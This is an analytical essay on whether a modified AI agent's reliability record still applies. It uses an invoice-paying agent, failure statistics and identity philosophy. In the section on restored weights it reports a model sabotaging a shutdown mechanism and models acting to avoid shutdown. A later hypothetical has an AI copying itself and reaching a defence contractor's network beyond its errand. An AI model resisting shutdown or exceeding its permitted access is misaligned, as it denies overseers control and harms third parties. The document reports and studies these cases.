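# Is a modified AI agent still the same system? Unchanged components versus equivalent behaviour as tests for inherited trust

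## The agent, its record and two meanings of "the same"

An AI agent is a program that uses a large language model to carry out a task over several steps, deciding at each step what to do next. Companies use agents to write software, answer customers and process paperwork. A company usually supervises a new agent closely, then less closely as the agent builds up a reliability record, meaning its logged successes and failures on real or representative tasks. But developers often swap in newer models, reword instructions and add tools, and after each change somebody has to decide how far the old record still counts. Inherited trust is confidence in a changed system based on the system's record before the change. There are two obvious tests for whether it is justified. Under the first, the record carries over if the agent's components are unchanged, and under the second, it carries over if the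 new version fails in the same way as the old one, whatever its components.

Suppose an agent pays a company's suppliers. It compares each invoice with the order, then either pays or stops and passes the invoice to a clerk. It has handled 10,000 invoices and failed on 200. It stopped 150 times when nothing was wrong, paid the wrong amount 40 times, and sent money to the wrong account 10 times. The company considered this good enough to let the agent pay without review. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's communications and media regulator, describes four levels of human involvement. At one end, a person approves every action. In between, a person approves only critical steps, such as payments above a set amount. At the other end, the agent needs no approval, and people at most audit its work afterwards. The invoice agent operates at this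 last level.

Now the company replaces the underlying model with a newer one and changes nothing else. It must decide whether the agent may keep making payments without review. If the company withdraws that permission, clerks go back to checking payments that are nearly always right. If it leaves the permission in place and the new model is worse at reading account numbers, the company may lose money to misdirected payments before anyone checks them.

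### What an agent consists of

An agent's configuration is everything that fixes how it acts. For the invoice agent the parts are these:

- Model weights: the numbers, set during training, with which the language model turns the text it receives into plans, decisions and further text.
- Prompts: standing instructions in ordinary language, for example to pay only when an invoice matches an order.
- Tools: the programs the agent can call, here the accounting database and the bank's payment system, together with the protocols for calling them.
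- Memory: stored information the agent can look up, such as earlier invoices or a note that a supplier has changed banks.
- Safeguards: limits on access, automatic checks, and rules about when a person must approve an action.
- Serving software: the programs that pass requests and settings to the model and run it on the company's or a vendor's machines.

Others divide the agent into different components. IMDA lists eight, with separate entries for planning, protocols and logging. *Trustworthy agents in practice*, an article from Anthropic, the AI company that makes the Claude models, lists four: the model, a "harness" of instructions and guardrails, the tools, and the environment in which the agent runs. Part of that environment falls under the agent's operating conditions, the term used here for the mix of tasks, users and surroundings in which it works. The differences matter only when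 someone wants to certify that "nothing has changed", because nobody checks a part that is missing from the list. Neither list has an entry for serving software.

That omission could have serious consequences. InfoQ (2025) reported that three bugs in the infrastructure that runs Claude together degraded the output of several models in August and September 2025. One bug sent requests to the wrong servers, and in the worst hour it affected 16% of requests to the model Sonnet 4. A customer who compared model names and prompts from before and after the bugs appeared would have found no difference.

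Changes to the software around a model can do similar damage. In the spring of 2026, users of Claude Code, a coding agent, complained that it had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes, none of them to a model. First, the company had lowered the default amount of reasoning before an answer. Second, it had tried to clear old reasoning once from any session that had been idle for an hour, but a bug repeated the clearing on every later turn, so the agent kept working with less and less access to the reasons for its choices. Third, it had added a line to the prompt that limited text between tool calls to 25 words and final responses to 100 unless the task needed more. Anthropic saw no loss from that line in several weeks of internal testing, but when it later ran a broader set of evaluations, one showed a 3% drop.

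A new model is the most obvious change a company can make to its invoice agent, but many other changes could also make the agent's record a poor guide to its future behaviour.

### Failure rate and failure distribution

A count of failures means little without a definition of failure. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, hold that a claim about reliability needs a definition of failure, a statement of the conditions of use, and evidence. They would count it as a success when an agent notices that its reasoning is incomplete and hands the case to a person. In the invoice record, the company counts a stop as a failure if the clerk then finds nothing wrong. If it left out these needless stops, the same log would contain 50 failures instead of 200.

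Under the company's definition, the failure rate is the probability that the agent fails on a task drawn from its operating conditions. The best estimate is 200 divided by 10,000, or 2%. The failure distribution is how the failures are spread across kinds of task, kinds of error and levels of harm. Of the invoice agent's failures, 75% are needless stops, 20% are wrong amounts and 5% are payments to the wrong account.

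Two agents can have the same failure rate but make very different mistakes. Imagine a second agent that also fails on 200 invoices in 10,000, or 2%, but with 100 needless stops, 40 wrong amounts and 60 payments to the wrong account. A sensible company would treat the two agents differently. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) criticises the usual practice of reporting a single success rate because it counts a harmless formatting error the same as a deleted file. In the paper's tests on τ-bench, a simulated customer-service desk where agents issue refunds and change bookings, wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation across the 15 models tested.

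One way to include harm in the figure is to multiply the failure rate by the average severity of a failure. Rabanser and colleagues do this for violations of an agent's rules, with weights of 0.25 for low severity, 0.5 for medium and 1 for high. Suppose the company uses those weights and rates a needless stop low, a wrong amount medium and a wrong account high. The first agent's average severity is then about 0.34, and its risk is 0.02 × 0.34, or 0.0068. The second agent's risk is 0.0105, more than 50% higher. This still understates the second agent's risk, because the weights treat one payment to a stranger as equal to four unnecessary questions to a clerk. Similarly, Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score because an average can hide a rare catastrophe.

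It also matters how the agent's errors are spread across kinds of task. If all 10 misdirected payments went to suppliers that had just changed banks, the company can have a clerk check payments to those suppliers and let the agent handle the rest. If the 10 have nothing in common, the company can't limit its checks to one kind of payment.

### What 10,000 invoices can establish

The 2% is an estimate. If the agent had received a different 10,000 invoices from the same suppliers, it might have failed on 185 or 220 of them. A 95% confidence interval expresses this margin of error. It is a range calculated by a method that, over many repetitions, produces ranges containing the true value 95% of the time. The ranges for the invoice agent are as follows.

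| Kind of failure | Count in 10,000 | Estimated rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needless stop | 150 | 1.5% | 1.3% to 1.8% |
| Wrong amount | 40 | 0.4% | 0.29% to 0.54% |
| Wrong account | 10 | 0.1% | 0.05% to 0.18% |
| All failures | 200 | 2.0% | 1.7% to 2.3% |

The record is least informative about the failures that matter most. The overall failure rate is known to within about a seventh of its value, but the true rate of misdirected payments could be half the estimate or nearly double it.

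What about a failure that has never happened? Say the agent has not once paid the same invoice twice. That does not make the probability zero, and a short calculation gives a ceiling. Let *p* be the true probability of a double payment on any one invoice. The probability of getting through *n* invoices without one is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Now look for the value of *p* at which so clean a run would have only a 5% chance:

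(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is very nearly −*p*. So *np* ≈ 3, and

*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

Under the statistical rule of three, the 95% upper bound on an agent's failure rate is about 3/*n* after *n* tasks with no failure. If the agent has processed 10,000 invoices without a double payment, the bound is about 0.0003, or 3 in 10,000. A company that pays 50,000 invoices a year therefore cannot rule out 15 double payments a year on this evidence.

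The same rule shows why a company would like to inherit a record instead of starting again. Suppose the agent with the new model handles 300 invoices and sends no payments to the wrong account. The bound is 3/300, or 1%, which is ten times the old version's estimated rate of 0.1%. The company would need about 3,000 invoices without a misdirected payment to bring the bound down to that rate.

All these figures assume that each invoice is a separate trial with the same chance of failure. Real failures tend to cluster. If one supplier redesigns its invoice, for example, the agent may misread thirty in a row. Pan and colleagues found clustering in California's self-driving car records, in which companies must report each time a test car drops out of autonomous mode. Waymo's cars seemed to do so about 2% less often per mile each month. But the monthly counts varied about twice as much as independent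 events would, and with a margin of error that allowed for this, the trend was indistinguishable from zero. Clustering of the same strength would widen the invoice agent's interval from 1.7–2.3% to about 1.6–2.4%. That is tolerable for the overall rate, but the interval for the 10 misdirected payments was already wide.

However many invoices the agent has processed, its record is good evidence only for the conditions in which it worked. If the 10,000 invoices came from domestic suppliers and hardly any were fraudulent, they are poor evidence of how the agent will handle foreign suppliers and even worse evidence of how it will handle fraudsters. Pan and colleagues treat evidence as valid only while the conditions of use stay materially unchanged, and they ask for measurements on the exact configuration in use. When a prompt, model or tool changes, they want the change documented and the affected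 parts retested, because the earlier evidence "may no longer be valid".

### Numerical and qualitative identity

People often put the argument as a question about whether the agent is still the same. Philosophers distinguish two meanings of "same". Things are qualitatively identical to the degree that they are alike, and fully so when they are exactly alike. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Identity* gives the example of a poodle and a Great Dane, which have some qualitative identity, and two poodles, which have more. Numerical identity holds only between a thing and itself, so it has no degrees.

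Two new laptops of the same model are qualitatively identical, or nearly so, but numerically distinct. If somebody dents one of them, it is still numerically the same laptop, but it is qualitatively different from before. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Identity Over Time* (2005), change seems to be just this combination, one and the same thing with different properties at different times. "We upgraded the agent" implies that one agent has changed, while "we replaced the agent" implies that there have been two, though both sentences could describe the same work. Aristotle distinguished changes that a thing survives, as a house survives a coat of paint, from those that destroy it, as when the house burns down. It is not obvious whether an agent survives having its underlying model replaced. The difficulty goes back to the Ship of Theseus, whose planks are replaced one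 at a time.

Settling such cases requires what philosophers call an identity criterion, a rule for deciding when *x* and *y* are the same thing of a given kind. In *A Trustworthiness-based Metaphysics of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, Ferrario (2025) considers the strictest criterion for man-made objects, which counts them as the same only if their physical make-up is the same, and finds it useless because nothing could persist through change. In *Agent Identity Evals*, Perrier and Bennett (2025) instead look at what an agent does, and define its identity as the set of attributes that stay within a fixed tolerance of one another over the period in question. These attributes are mostly the agent's descriptions of its own role and goals, which would be of limited interest to a company worried about an agent's access to its bank account, but the same definition could be applied to the agent's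 failures.

Under component identity, a system is the same if every listed part of its configuration is unchanged. Under behavioural equivalence, two systems count as the same if their behaviour, here their failures, matches within a stated tolerance, which is the kind of claim that statisticians examine with equivalence tests. The invoice agent stopped being the same system by component identity when the company replaced the model, and no test result could change that. Whether it is still the same by behavioural equivalence can't be decided until the new version has handled enough invoices.

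The company cannot tell directly from either verdict whether it may rely on the 10,000 invoices. Suppose it had left the model alone and bought a foreign subsidiary instead. Every component is unchanged, so the agent is the same system by the first criterion, and on any ordinary view it is numerically the same agent. But invoices now arrive in other languages and currencies, and the old 2% is no guide to how often it will fail on them. Or suppose a sister company with the same suppliers installs an exact copy of the original agent. The copy is a numerically distinct agent, but the sister company would be foolish to ignore how the original did on its 10,000 invoices.

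Whether the agent is the same system and whether its record still applies are therefore different questions, and the answer to one can be yes while the answer to the other is no. Before concluding that the same system's record still applies, the company has to know that the operating conditions have not shifted. Before concluding that a different system's record is void, it has to know that the difference affects how the agent fails. A record can also still apply in part. If the bank's software blocks every payment to an account that is not on an approved list, the evidence that this block works does not obviously lapse because a different model is now requesting the payments.

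## Puzzles of replaced, reassembled and copied systems

Philosophers have argued since antiquity about whether a thing stays the same when its parts are replaced, usually with a ship as the example. The Greek biographer Plutarch wrote that the Athenians preserved the ship in which their mythical king Theseus had come home from Crete, replacing its planks as they decayed. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Material Constitution*, they eventually replaced every part, and philosophers in Athens debated whether the ship on display was still the ship of Theseus.

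It is hard to see why the answer matters when there is only one ship. The English philosopher Thomas Hobbes added a second in a passage on the ship of Theseus in his *Elements of Philosophy* (1655). Somebody keeps the old planks as the Athenians discard them, then puts them back together in their original order. The repaired ship has existed all along and the rebuilt ship has all the original wood, so each has a good claim to be the ship of Theseus. But they can't both be the original, because they would then be the same ship, and there are two of them.

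Puzzles of this kind have long had a practical side. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells a comic scene by the ancient playwright Epicharmus, in which a debtor argues that a man is only his matter, and that because his matter has changed since he took out the loan, he is not the man who owes the money. The creditor hits him. When the debtor protests, the creditor replies that he is no longer the man who struck the blow. A software vendor could make the debtor's argument after an agent sends money to the wrong account, claiming that it is no longer the same agent because its prompt has since been reworded.

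### Four answers and their costs

The strictest answer is that a thing stays the same only if it keeps all its parts. Philosophers call this mereological essentialism, after mereology, the study of parts and wholes, and Roderick Chisholm defended it in the 1970s. If he was right, the ship of Theseus ceased to exist when its first plank was replaced. A ship rebuilt from the old planks might still be the original, but only if a collection of planks continues to exist while the planks are scattered, or can come back into existence afterwards, and Chisholm changed his mind about that. The theory also implies that destroying one particle of a statue would destroy the statue, and likewise for a person. Chisholm softened this by allowing a looser, everyday sense of "same", in which the statue survives if a very similar successor takes its place. Anyone relying on a thing's record would want the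 looser sense, since almost everything people knew about the old statue is true of its successor. However, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Chisholm left it unclear what makes one thing the successor of another.

The repaired ship has a different advantage, its continuous history. Hobbes thought continuity was the right standard for some things. A river is the same river as long as it flows from the same source, whatever water is in it, and a city is the same city as long as its acts proceed from the same institution. He also saw that if sameness of matter were the standard for people, nobody could punish the man who committed a crime, because his body would have changed in the meantime.

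*Thomas Hobbes and Thomas White on Identity and Discontinuous Existence* (Adriaenssen and Alma, 2021) traces Hobbes's shifting views on when a ship remains the same ship. His friend Thomas White had argued in 1642 that nothing that has ceased to exist can come back. In a reply he never published, Hobbes held that a ship lasts only while it can sail. If the sailors remove the rudder, the ship ceases to exist, and fitting a new rudder creates a numerically different ship. Yet in the same work he held that a ship taken apart and rebuilt from the same planks is the same ship, although the gap in its history is at least as large. By 1655 he had settled on matter as the test of identity. A ship with none of its original wood is a different ship, and a ship with some of it is "partly the same, and partly not".

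One problem for continuity is that a thing's history can have a gap. A watch in pieces on a repairer's bench has stopped being a watch, but its owner expects the same one back. The other problem is that a thing can divide. When an amoeba splits, each half has an unbroken history going back to the original amoeba.

Function is another possible test of identity, but it can't distinguish one artefact from others of its kind. Ferrario quotes the philosopher Hilary Kornblith's view that, for the most part, two artefacts belong to the same kind if they perform the same function. This is plausible as a test for kinds, but it can't identify an individual ship, since both of Hobbes's ships can sail and so can others. It is also unclear how the test applies to something that temporarily can't perform its function, like a folded chair.

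David Wiggins, a British philosopher, combined continuity with function in a short book, *Identity and Spatio-Temporal Continuity* (1967), and revised the approach over several decades. A review of *Sameness and Substance Renewed* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews explains one of the approach's main claims: whenever *a* is *b*, there is some kind of thing, such as a ship or a clock, for which *a* is the same one as *b*. Tracing a thing through time therefore means tracing it as a thing of that kind, and an artefact's kind depends largely on what it is for. The repaired ship is the same ship provided that it remained a ship throughout, which it would not have done if the Athenians had gradually turned it into a shed.

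The combination handles most everyday repairs well, but it has difficulty with things that have two functions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Substance* gives the example of a sword-stick, which is both a sword and a walking stick. Wiggins replied that if it can no longer serve as a sword, the sword-stick has ceased to exist and a walking stick has replaced it. The encyclopedia calls this ad hoc, and a parallel case with agents supports that criticism. Suppose an agent both pays invoices and answers suppliers' emails, and the company takes away its access to the bank. By Wiggins's reasoning, a new agent now answers the emails, yet the old agent's record on emails is still as good a guide to how they will be answered as it was the day before.

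### Four puzzles about agents

Model weights are numbers, so many machines can hold the same ones at once, whereas a plank can be in only one ship at a time. "The same parts" is therefore a weaker requirement for agents than for ships. If two companies run identical weights, prompts, tools and everything else on the list, their agents are the same system under component identity, even though two agents are running. Chisholm's theory would never count two ships as one in this way, because they would be made of different pieces of wood.

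The invoice agent from the previous section takes the ship's place in three of the puzzles below, and the table compares each later agent with the original. The last row compares two releases of a single model.

| Puzzle | Component identity | Behavioural equivalence |
|---|---|---|
| The company replaces the parts one at a time until none is original | Different from the first replacement onwards | The same for as long as its failures match the original's within the tolerance |
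| The company restores the archived original and runs it beside the updated agent | Restored agent the same, updated agent different; if only the weights come from the archive, both different | Both, one or neither the same, depending on how they fail |
| The company copies the agent, and the two copies then diverge | Both the same at the moment of copying; each different once any listed part changes | Both the same at first; each remains so until its failures fall outside the tolerance |
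| A developer releases one model with two sets of safeguards | Different, although the weights are the same | Possibly the same on ordinary tasks, probably different on tasks that trigger the safeguards |

**Gradual replacement.** Suppose the company rewords a sentence of the prompt in January, changes the accounting database in March, and works through the other parts until it replaces the model in November. Under component identity, the agent became a different system in January because of one sentence, and the new model in November did not change that verdict. In the law article *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) describe a similar agent that starts on one model and over time receives updated weights, a modified prompt and new conversations. To decide whether it is still the same agent, they look to its goals and beliefs rather than its parts, but they concede that continuity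 in these does not settle how much change an agent can survive.

By Wiggins's combination, this is clearly one agent, because it paid invoices without interruption from January to November. But it could still send three times as many payments to the wrong account in November than in January. The company would need to look at the failures to find out.

**Restored weights.** Suppose clerks complain about the November model, and an engineer restores the January agent from a backup and runs it alongside the new one. This is like Hobbes's rebuilt ship, except that stored weights do not decay. White would have denied that the restored agent is the original, because it had stopped existing for a time. But months in storage do not change how the model reads an invoice.

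If forty suppliers have changed banks since January, the restored memory holds forty wrong account numbers. The agent passes the test of component identity because every component is exactly as it was, but it may pay invoices into closed accounts. The engineer can prevent this by updating the memory, but the agent then fails the test even though it pays the suppliers correctly.

AI companies already face the question of whether restoring a model's weights brings back the agent. Arbel and colleagues point out that Anthropic promised in November 2025 to preserve the weights of its models, partly because models had acted to avoid shutdown. The reasoning is that a model has less reason to resist being switched off if a copy survives. Arbel and colleagues reply that this works only if the goals belong to the weights. If they belong to a single conversation, or to a group of cooperating agents,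 the archive preserves something else. They cite experiments by Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, in which OpenAI's model o3 sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs. When the researchers told models that the computer held their only copy, resistance rose in those that had already shown it. This suggests at least some models behave differently depending on whether copies of them exist, though it doesn't settle what an agent is.

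**Copies that diverge.** The company opens a second office and has to choose what to copy when it installs the agent there. Arbel and colleagues list three options: the weights alone, the weights with the prompts, or everything including the conversation so far. If the company copies everything, the two agents start out the same by either criterion.

Under component identity, the copied agents do not remain the same system for long. Each agent writes notes to its memory as it works, for example that a supplier has moved. Because memory is a listed component, an agent is no longer the same system once it saves a note. The original agent had this problem even before it was copied, since it was already changing its own configuration. The company could avoid the problem by listing the software that manages the memory but not the memory's contents. But then two agents could count as the same system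 even if one had the wrong account number for every supplier.

**One model, two sets of safeguards.** Suppose a developer releases one model in two versions. The first is open to everybody and has strict safeguards on cybersecurity and biology. The second has looser safeguards, and only organisations that work in those fields can apply for it. Safeguards are part of the configuration, so the two versions are different systems under component identity.

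Whether the two releases behave equivalently is likely to depend on the work. An invoice agent might fail on the same invoices with either release, because paying invoices rarely involves cybersecurity or biology. A security researcher could notice a large difference, since the strict safeguards may block a legitimate request that the other release might allow. The researcher would count that block as a failure, though it would be a success if the same request came from a criminal.

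Hobbes advised asking by what name we are calling the thing. For example, an old man is the same man as he was in infancy but not the same body. Peter Geach, a twentieth-century British philosopher, went further and denied that there is such a thing as being the same without qualification. On his view, the two releases can be the same model and different products. Wiggins rejected Geach's theory and would presumably say that "the model" and "the product" refer to different things. People can use a record without settling this dispute, as long as the record states whether it describes the model or the product.

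### "Close enough" is not transitive

Hobbes's argument against having two originals relies on identity being transitive, meaning that if *a* is *b* and *b* is *c*, then *a* is *c*. Component identity is transitive too, because if nothing on the list changed between versions A and B, or between B and C, then nothing on it changed between A and C.

Behavioural equivalence is different because it allows a tolerance. Suppose the company treats two versions as equivalent if their failure rates differ by no more than 0.5 percentage points, a threshold called the equivalence margin. Version A fails on 2.0% of invoices, version B on 2.4% and version C on 2.8%. A and B are equivalent, and so are B and C, but A and C are not, because their rates differ by 0.8 points.

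In general, write *p* for a version's failure rate and δ for the margin. If

|*p*(A) − *p*(B)| ≤ δ and |*p*(B) − *p*(C)| ≤ δ,

then all that follows about A and C is that

|*p*(A) − *p*(C)| ≤ 2δ.

After *k* updates the gap can be as large as *k*δ, so a company that compares each version only with the previous one may end up with a system very different from the version that produced the record.

Ferrario states the usual formal requirement that an identity criterion must rest on an equivalence relation. Everything must stand in the relation to itself, the relation must hold in both directions if it holds in one, and it must be transitive. Behavioural equivalence with a tolerance above zero is not transitive, so despite its name it is not an equivalence relation. Setting the tolerance to zero would restore transitivity, but no finite number of invoices could show that two failure rates are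 exactly equal.

Another way out is to sort versions into bands, say 1% up to 2% and 2% up to 3%, and call two versions the same if they fall in the same band. That relation is transitive, but it puts 1.99% and 2.01% in different bands and 1.01% and 1.99% in the same one, which is useless to anyone deciding whether to let an agent pay without review. The company would do better to keep the tolerance and drop the claim about identity. With a margin of 0.5 points, 2.0% is not a good enough estimate for version C, which is what the company wanted to know.

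### Two copies, one record

The rebuilt ship's claim to be the original rests on its planks and the repaired ship's on its history, so philosophers can prefer one claim to the other. When the company makes two perfect copies of an agent and deletes the original, neither copy has the better claim. If both were numerically identical to the original, they would be identical to each other, but they are not, because the company can switch one off while the other keeps working. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that several theories that can handle the ship case, including Geach's, fail on symmetrical splits like this one.

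The American philosopher David Lewis had an answer that can handle copying. He held that objects stretch through time as roads stretch through space, with different parts at different times. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains the idea with New York's State Route 9A and the West Side Highway, two roads that share a stretch of tarmac. Similarly, Lewis would say that there were two agents from the start, which shared everything they did before the copying. Many people find it hard to believe that two agents were paying each invoice when there seemed to be only one.

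Both offices can rely on the original's record of 10,000 invoices as long as they receive the same sort of invoice, just as the sister company can with its exact copy. Lewis's theory implies this, but it holds without the theory, even if neither copy *is* the original. A record is information, so one office can use it without leaving any less for the other. Derek Parfit drew a related conclusion about people who divide.

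When the company pools the copies' records, it has to count the original's work only once. Suppose the original handled 10,000 invoices without paying any twice, and each of the two copies then handles 5,000 more without a double payment. If the copies are still alike, the company can pool all 20,000 invoices, and the rule of three gives an upper bound on the double-payment rate of 3/20,000, or 1.5 in 10,000. Crediting each copy with a record of 15,000 and adding the two gives 30,000 invoices and a bound of 1 in 10,000, which is too low because the original's 10,000 invoices are counted twice.

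Copying also increases the harm a given failure rate can do. The original sent about 0.1% of payments to the wrong account, or roughly 50 a year for a company with 50,000 invoices a year. If a copy handles another 50,000, the expected number of misdirected payments rises to 100 a year. The failures may also happen at the same time, since a redesigned invoice that causes errors in one system will probably cause them in the other.

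### Counting agents to assign liability

After an agent causes harm, somebody has to establish which agent did it. Arbel and colleagues imagine a household in 2030 that accepts Claude's offer to speed up its internet connection. Claude makes seventeen copies of itself and brings in models from other companies. Three months later the FBI arrives, because the home network has been connecting through a defence contractor's access points. Some of the AI agents involved no longer exist, and nobody admits to running the version of Claude that approved the connection. Arbel and colleagues ask how many AI agents the story contains. The Claudes could be one agent, since they began as identical copies, or eighteen, since each had its own task and memory.

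Arbel and colleagues distinguish two kinds of identification that the law might need. "Thin" identification ties each action of an AI to a human who can answer for it. Some legal scholars, such as Jack Balkin, think this is enough, because the law's only task is to divide rights and duties among people. Arbel and colleagues disagree, because an owner may take every reasonable care and still be unable to predict or monitor what an agent does. They want the law to be able to penalise the agent itself, for instance by taking its assets. That requires "thick" identification, which sorts AIs into lasting units with coherent goals.

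They use a story about identical twins, Anna and Betty, to show why the sorting has to follow goals. Whenever either twin does wrong, Anna gets the blame. If Betty cares nothing for Anna, punishing Anna will not deter Betty, so the law has to tell them apart. But if each twin is content as long as one of them gets what she wants, Anna will happily confess to what Betty did, and only punishing both will work. For the purpose of deterrence, these twins are a single agent. Copies of an AI model could be like either pair, and counting the components would not reveal which.

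This way of counting does not work for reliability records. Two agents may share every goal while one is much worse at reading account numbers. They might count as one agent for liability, but a company that merged their records would overestimate the worse agent's reliability and underestimate the better one's.

Arbel and colleagues propose to avoid the puzzles by creating a new legal entity, the "algorithmic corporation" or A-corp, owned by humans and run by AIs. It could hold property, make contracts and be sued, and each of its actions would need a digital certificate. They expect the AIs in charge to share control only with AIs that have the same goals, since others might waste the assets. This prediction comes from economic theory and assumes that AIs will have goals stable enough for penalties to work. The case for a registered owner is simpler, because an ordinary corporation stays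 liable for its debts even after every employee and shareholder has changed. A company therefore could not use the argument of Epicharmus's debtor to escape a debt.

If an A-corp failed to pay a supplier, the supplier would know whom to sue, whatever had happened to the models inside it, but a customer deciding whether to let the same A-corp make payments without review would still need to know which model was processing the invoices.

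## The case for requiring unchanged components

A customer has good reason to ask which model is processing the invoices, because a record is evidence about whatever produced it. The invoice agent failed on 200 of 10,000 invoices because of its model, prompt, tools and memory. If these stay the same and the same sort of invoice keeps arriving, the company has no reason to expect a different failure rate. If the company changes any of them, the old log describes a mechanism that is no longer in use.

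### The argument step by step

Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, sets out the calculation behind this, which comes from traditional software engineering. Let *P*(*x*) be the probability that the next task is *x*, and let *q*(*x*) be the probability that the agent fails when it is given *x*. The failure rate *p* is then a sum over all possible tasks:

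*p* = Σ *P*(*x*) *q*(*x*)

In Zhao's simplest case, a program always responds to the same input in the same way, so *q*(*x*) is either 0 or 1. For an agent, *q*(*x*) can be anywhere from 0 to 1, because the agent may pay an invoice correctly on Monday and get the same invoice wrong on Tuesday.

1. The agent's configuration determines *q*, its probability of failing on each task.
2. The operating conditions determine *P*, how often each task arrives.
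3. If neither changes, *p* cannot change either, whatever its value.
4. The 10,000 logged invoices are a sample taken under that *P* and *q*, so they are as good a guide to *p* next month as they were last month.
5. If the configuration changes, *q* may change for any task, and nothing in the old log limits by how much.

The third step holds for every possible task, including untested ones. Suppose one invoice in 50,000 prints its total in two currencies, and the agent always pays the wrong one. There is an 82% chance that no such invoice was among the first 10,000, so the company probably doesn't know about the problem. But an unchanged agent will continue to make about one such wrong payment a year. A new model might read this invoice correctly and fail on a hundred other rare ones. The company could run the new model on all 10,000 old invoices and still learn very little about kinds of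 invoice that are not among them.

Rare faults matter a lot in ordinary software. Zhao cites Adams's study of nine large IBM products, in which about a third of the observed faults each caused a failure roughly once in 5,000 years of use. A hundred such faults together add 0.02 failures a year, while a single fault that causes a failure every five years adds 0.2. A few months of testing would probably reveal neither kind. Twenty years of use without a failure would be good evidence that a program has no five-year fault, but that evidence no longer applies if somebody rewrites the program.

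A changed agent isn't necessarily worse. Replacing the model removes a reason for the company to trust the agent, but it isn't evidence against the agent. An unchanged agent also still has its unknown weaknesses.

### Checking that nothing has changed

To apply component identity, the company needs a list of parts and a way to check each one. For files, the usual method is a cryptographic hash, a short string of characters that a program computes from a file's contents. Changing one letter of the file produces a completely different hash, and two different files will almost never have the same hash by accident, so the company can compare two short strings instead of rereading a long prompt.

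*Anumati* (2026), a scheme for recording agents' consent to policies, computes one hash from the model's identifier, the list of tools and the reasoning settings, which include the standing prompt. It sorts these fields alphabetically first so that their order doesn't affect the hash. When the hash changes, the system re-evaluates the agent's policy claims. *Recursive Governance* (2026), a framework for financial institutions, proposes a registry that holds a hash of each approved prompt. Every time the agent runs, software compares the hash of the prompt in use with the registered one. If they differ, the software raises an alert and suspends the agent until someone reviews the change.

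A company that rents its model from a vendor cannot hash the weights, because it never sees them. Usually the most it can do is pin the version, which means requesting a particular dated release instead of the vendor's latest. Pinning protects the company from an announced upgrade, but the company is checking only the release's name. *Anumati*'s hash has the same weakness. It covers the model's identifier and not the weights, so it would stay the same if a vendor ran different weights under the old name.

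Vendors can also run the same model in noticeably different ways. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an evaluation of vendors serving Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 model. Some reached only 61–72% similarity to a reference version on rough statistics about how the model called tools. Statistical tests on a vendor's outputs can catch some substitutions, but a customer who runs them is testing behaviour rather than checking components.

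| Check | What it can detect | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| List of parts | A part that somebody added or removed | A change inside a part, or a part that nobody listed |
| Hash of a stored file | Any change to the file | Whether the running agent uses that file |
| Hash compared at every run | A change to the prompt or code in use | Changes to anything outside the hash |
| Pinned model version | A switch to a release with another name | Changes in how the vendor runs the named release |

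*Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) gives the example of a regulator that allows only version 2.1 of a model in some field of finance. If an agent were secretly running version 3.0-beta, its recorded "fingerprint" of hashes and version tags would not match that of the approved version, and the regulator would find out. This works if the tag comes from the running software, but an operator who enters the tag by hand can hide the new version by entering 2.1.

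Hashes also produce false alarms. A hash changes when a programmer corrects the spelling in a code comment or when somebody rearranges the weights without changing any output.

### Which parts belong on the list

Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, propose a longer list than the ones from IMDA and Anthropic. To identify an agent in use, they record at least:

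- the model and its version
- the harness, meaning the software that runs the model and carries out its tool calls, with its policy settings
- the catalogue of tools
- the agent's credentials and roles
- the operating environment, including the platform that hosts the model
- the accountable owner
- the time at which this configuration was in force

Credentials are an important addition to the list of components. An agent that can only read the accounts cannot send money to a stranger, however badly it misreads an invoice, so giving the same model and prompt the ability to make payments changes the failure distribution. For a reliability record, a part belongs on the list if changing it could change *q* for some task. Serving software meets this criterion. The owner's name is useful to a bank supervisor, but it doesn't belong on this list because a change of owner does not by itself affect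 how the agent reads account numbers.

Other lists serve other purposes. Zhao and Zhao (2026), in *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents*, ask what has to continue for an agent to remain the same agent when its user changes computers, chat applications and AI providers. They list three things: the agent's installed identity, such as its name, relationships and values; its private memory, including unfinished work; and its "body", meaning its code, prompts, tools and policies. They treat the model, the harness and the host computer as replaceable.

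These three parts do not have to stay fixed. Memory may grow, and the body may change through reviewed revisions, as long as each version has a traceable history. A move to a new model or machine must meet six conditions: the agent keeps its identity and the history of that identity; its memory continues from before the move; it runs the same revision of its code, unless someone has separately approved a new one; only one copy at a time has authority to act; any gain or loss of capability is visible; and labels from the new model or machine do not overwrite the agent's name. The authority condition addresses the copying puzzle. If someone copies an agent's files to two servers, both copies have the same name and memories, but only the authorised one may continue the agent's work.

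Zhao and Zhao tried this on an agent already in use. They moved it from a laptop to a desktop and back, then replaced OpenAI's Codex with Anthropic's Claude Code, and finally Slack with Telegram. The hashes of its identity and memory, the revision of its code and the identifiers of 22 past tasks all stayed the same. In a separate supervised study, agents began a small arithmetic task in Codex, continued it in another system called Muse, and returned to Codex. All five ordinary round trips succeeded at the first attempt. Relying on the version identifier to check the code would have caused a false alarm in that study, because the identifier was different on the Muse side although the source files were identical. Zhao and Zhao therefore compared the files themselves.

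Their definition suits a person who has spent a year teaching an assistant about her work and wants to keep it when she changes provider, or an organisation that has to know which copy is responsible for an unfinished task. It does not suit a reliability record, because it counts the invoice agent as the same agent after the company has replaced the part that reads the invoices. Zhao and Zhao say that their results do not establish behavioural equivalence, and they do not estimate reliability. Five successes in five attempts would in any case be compatible, at the 95% level, with a failure rate of up to 45%.

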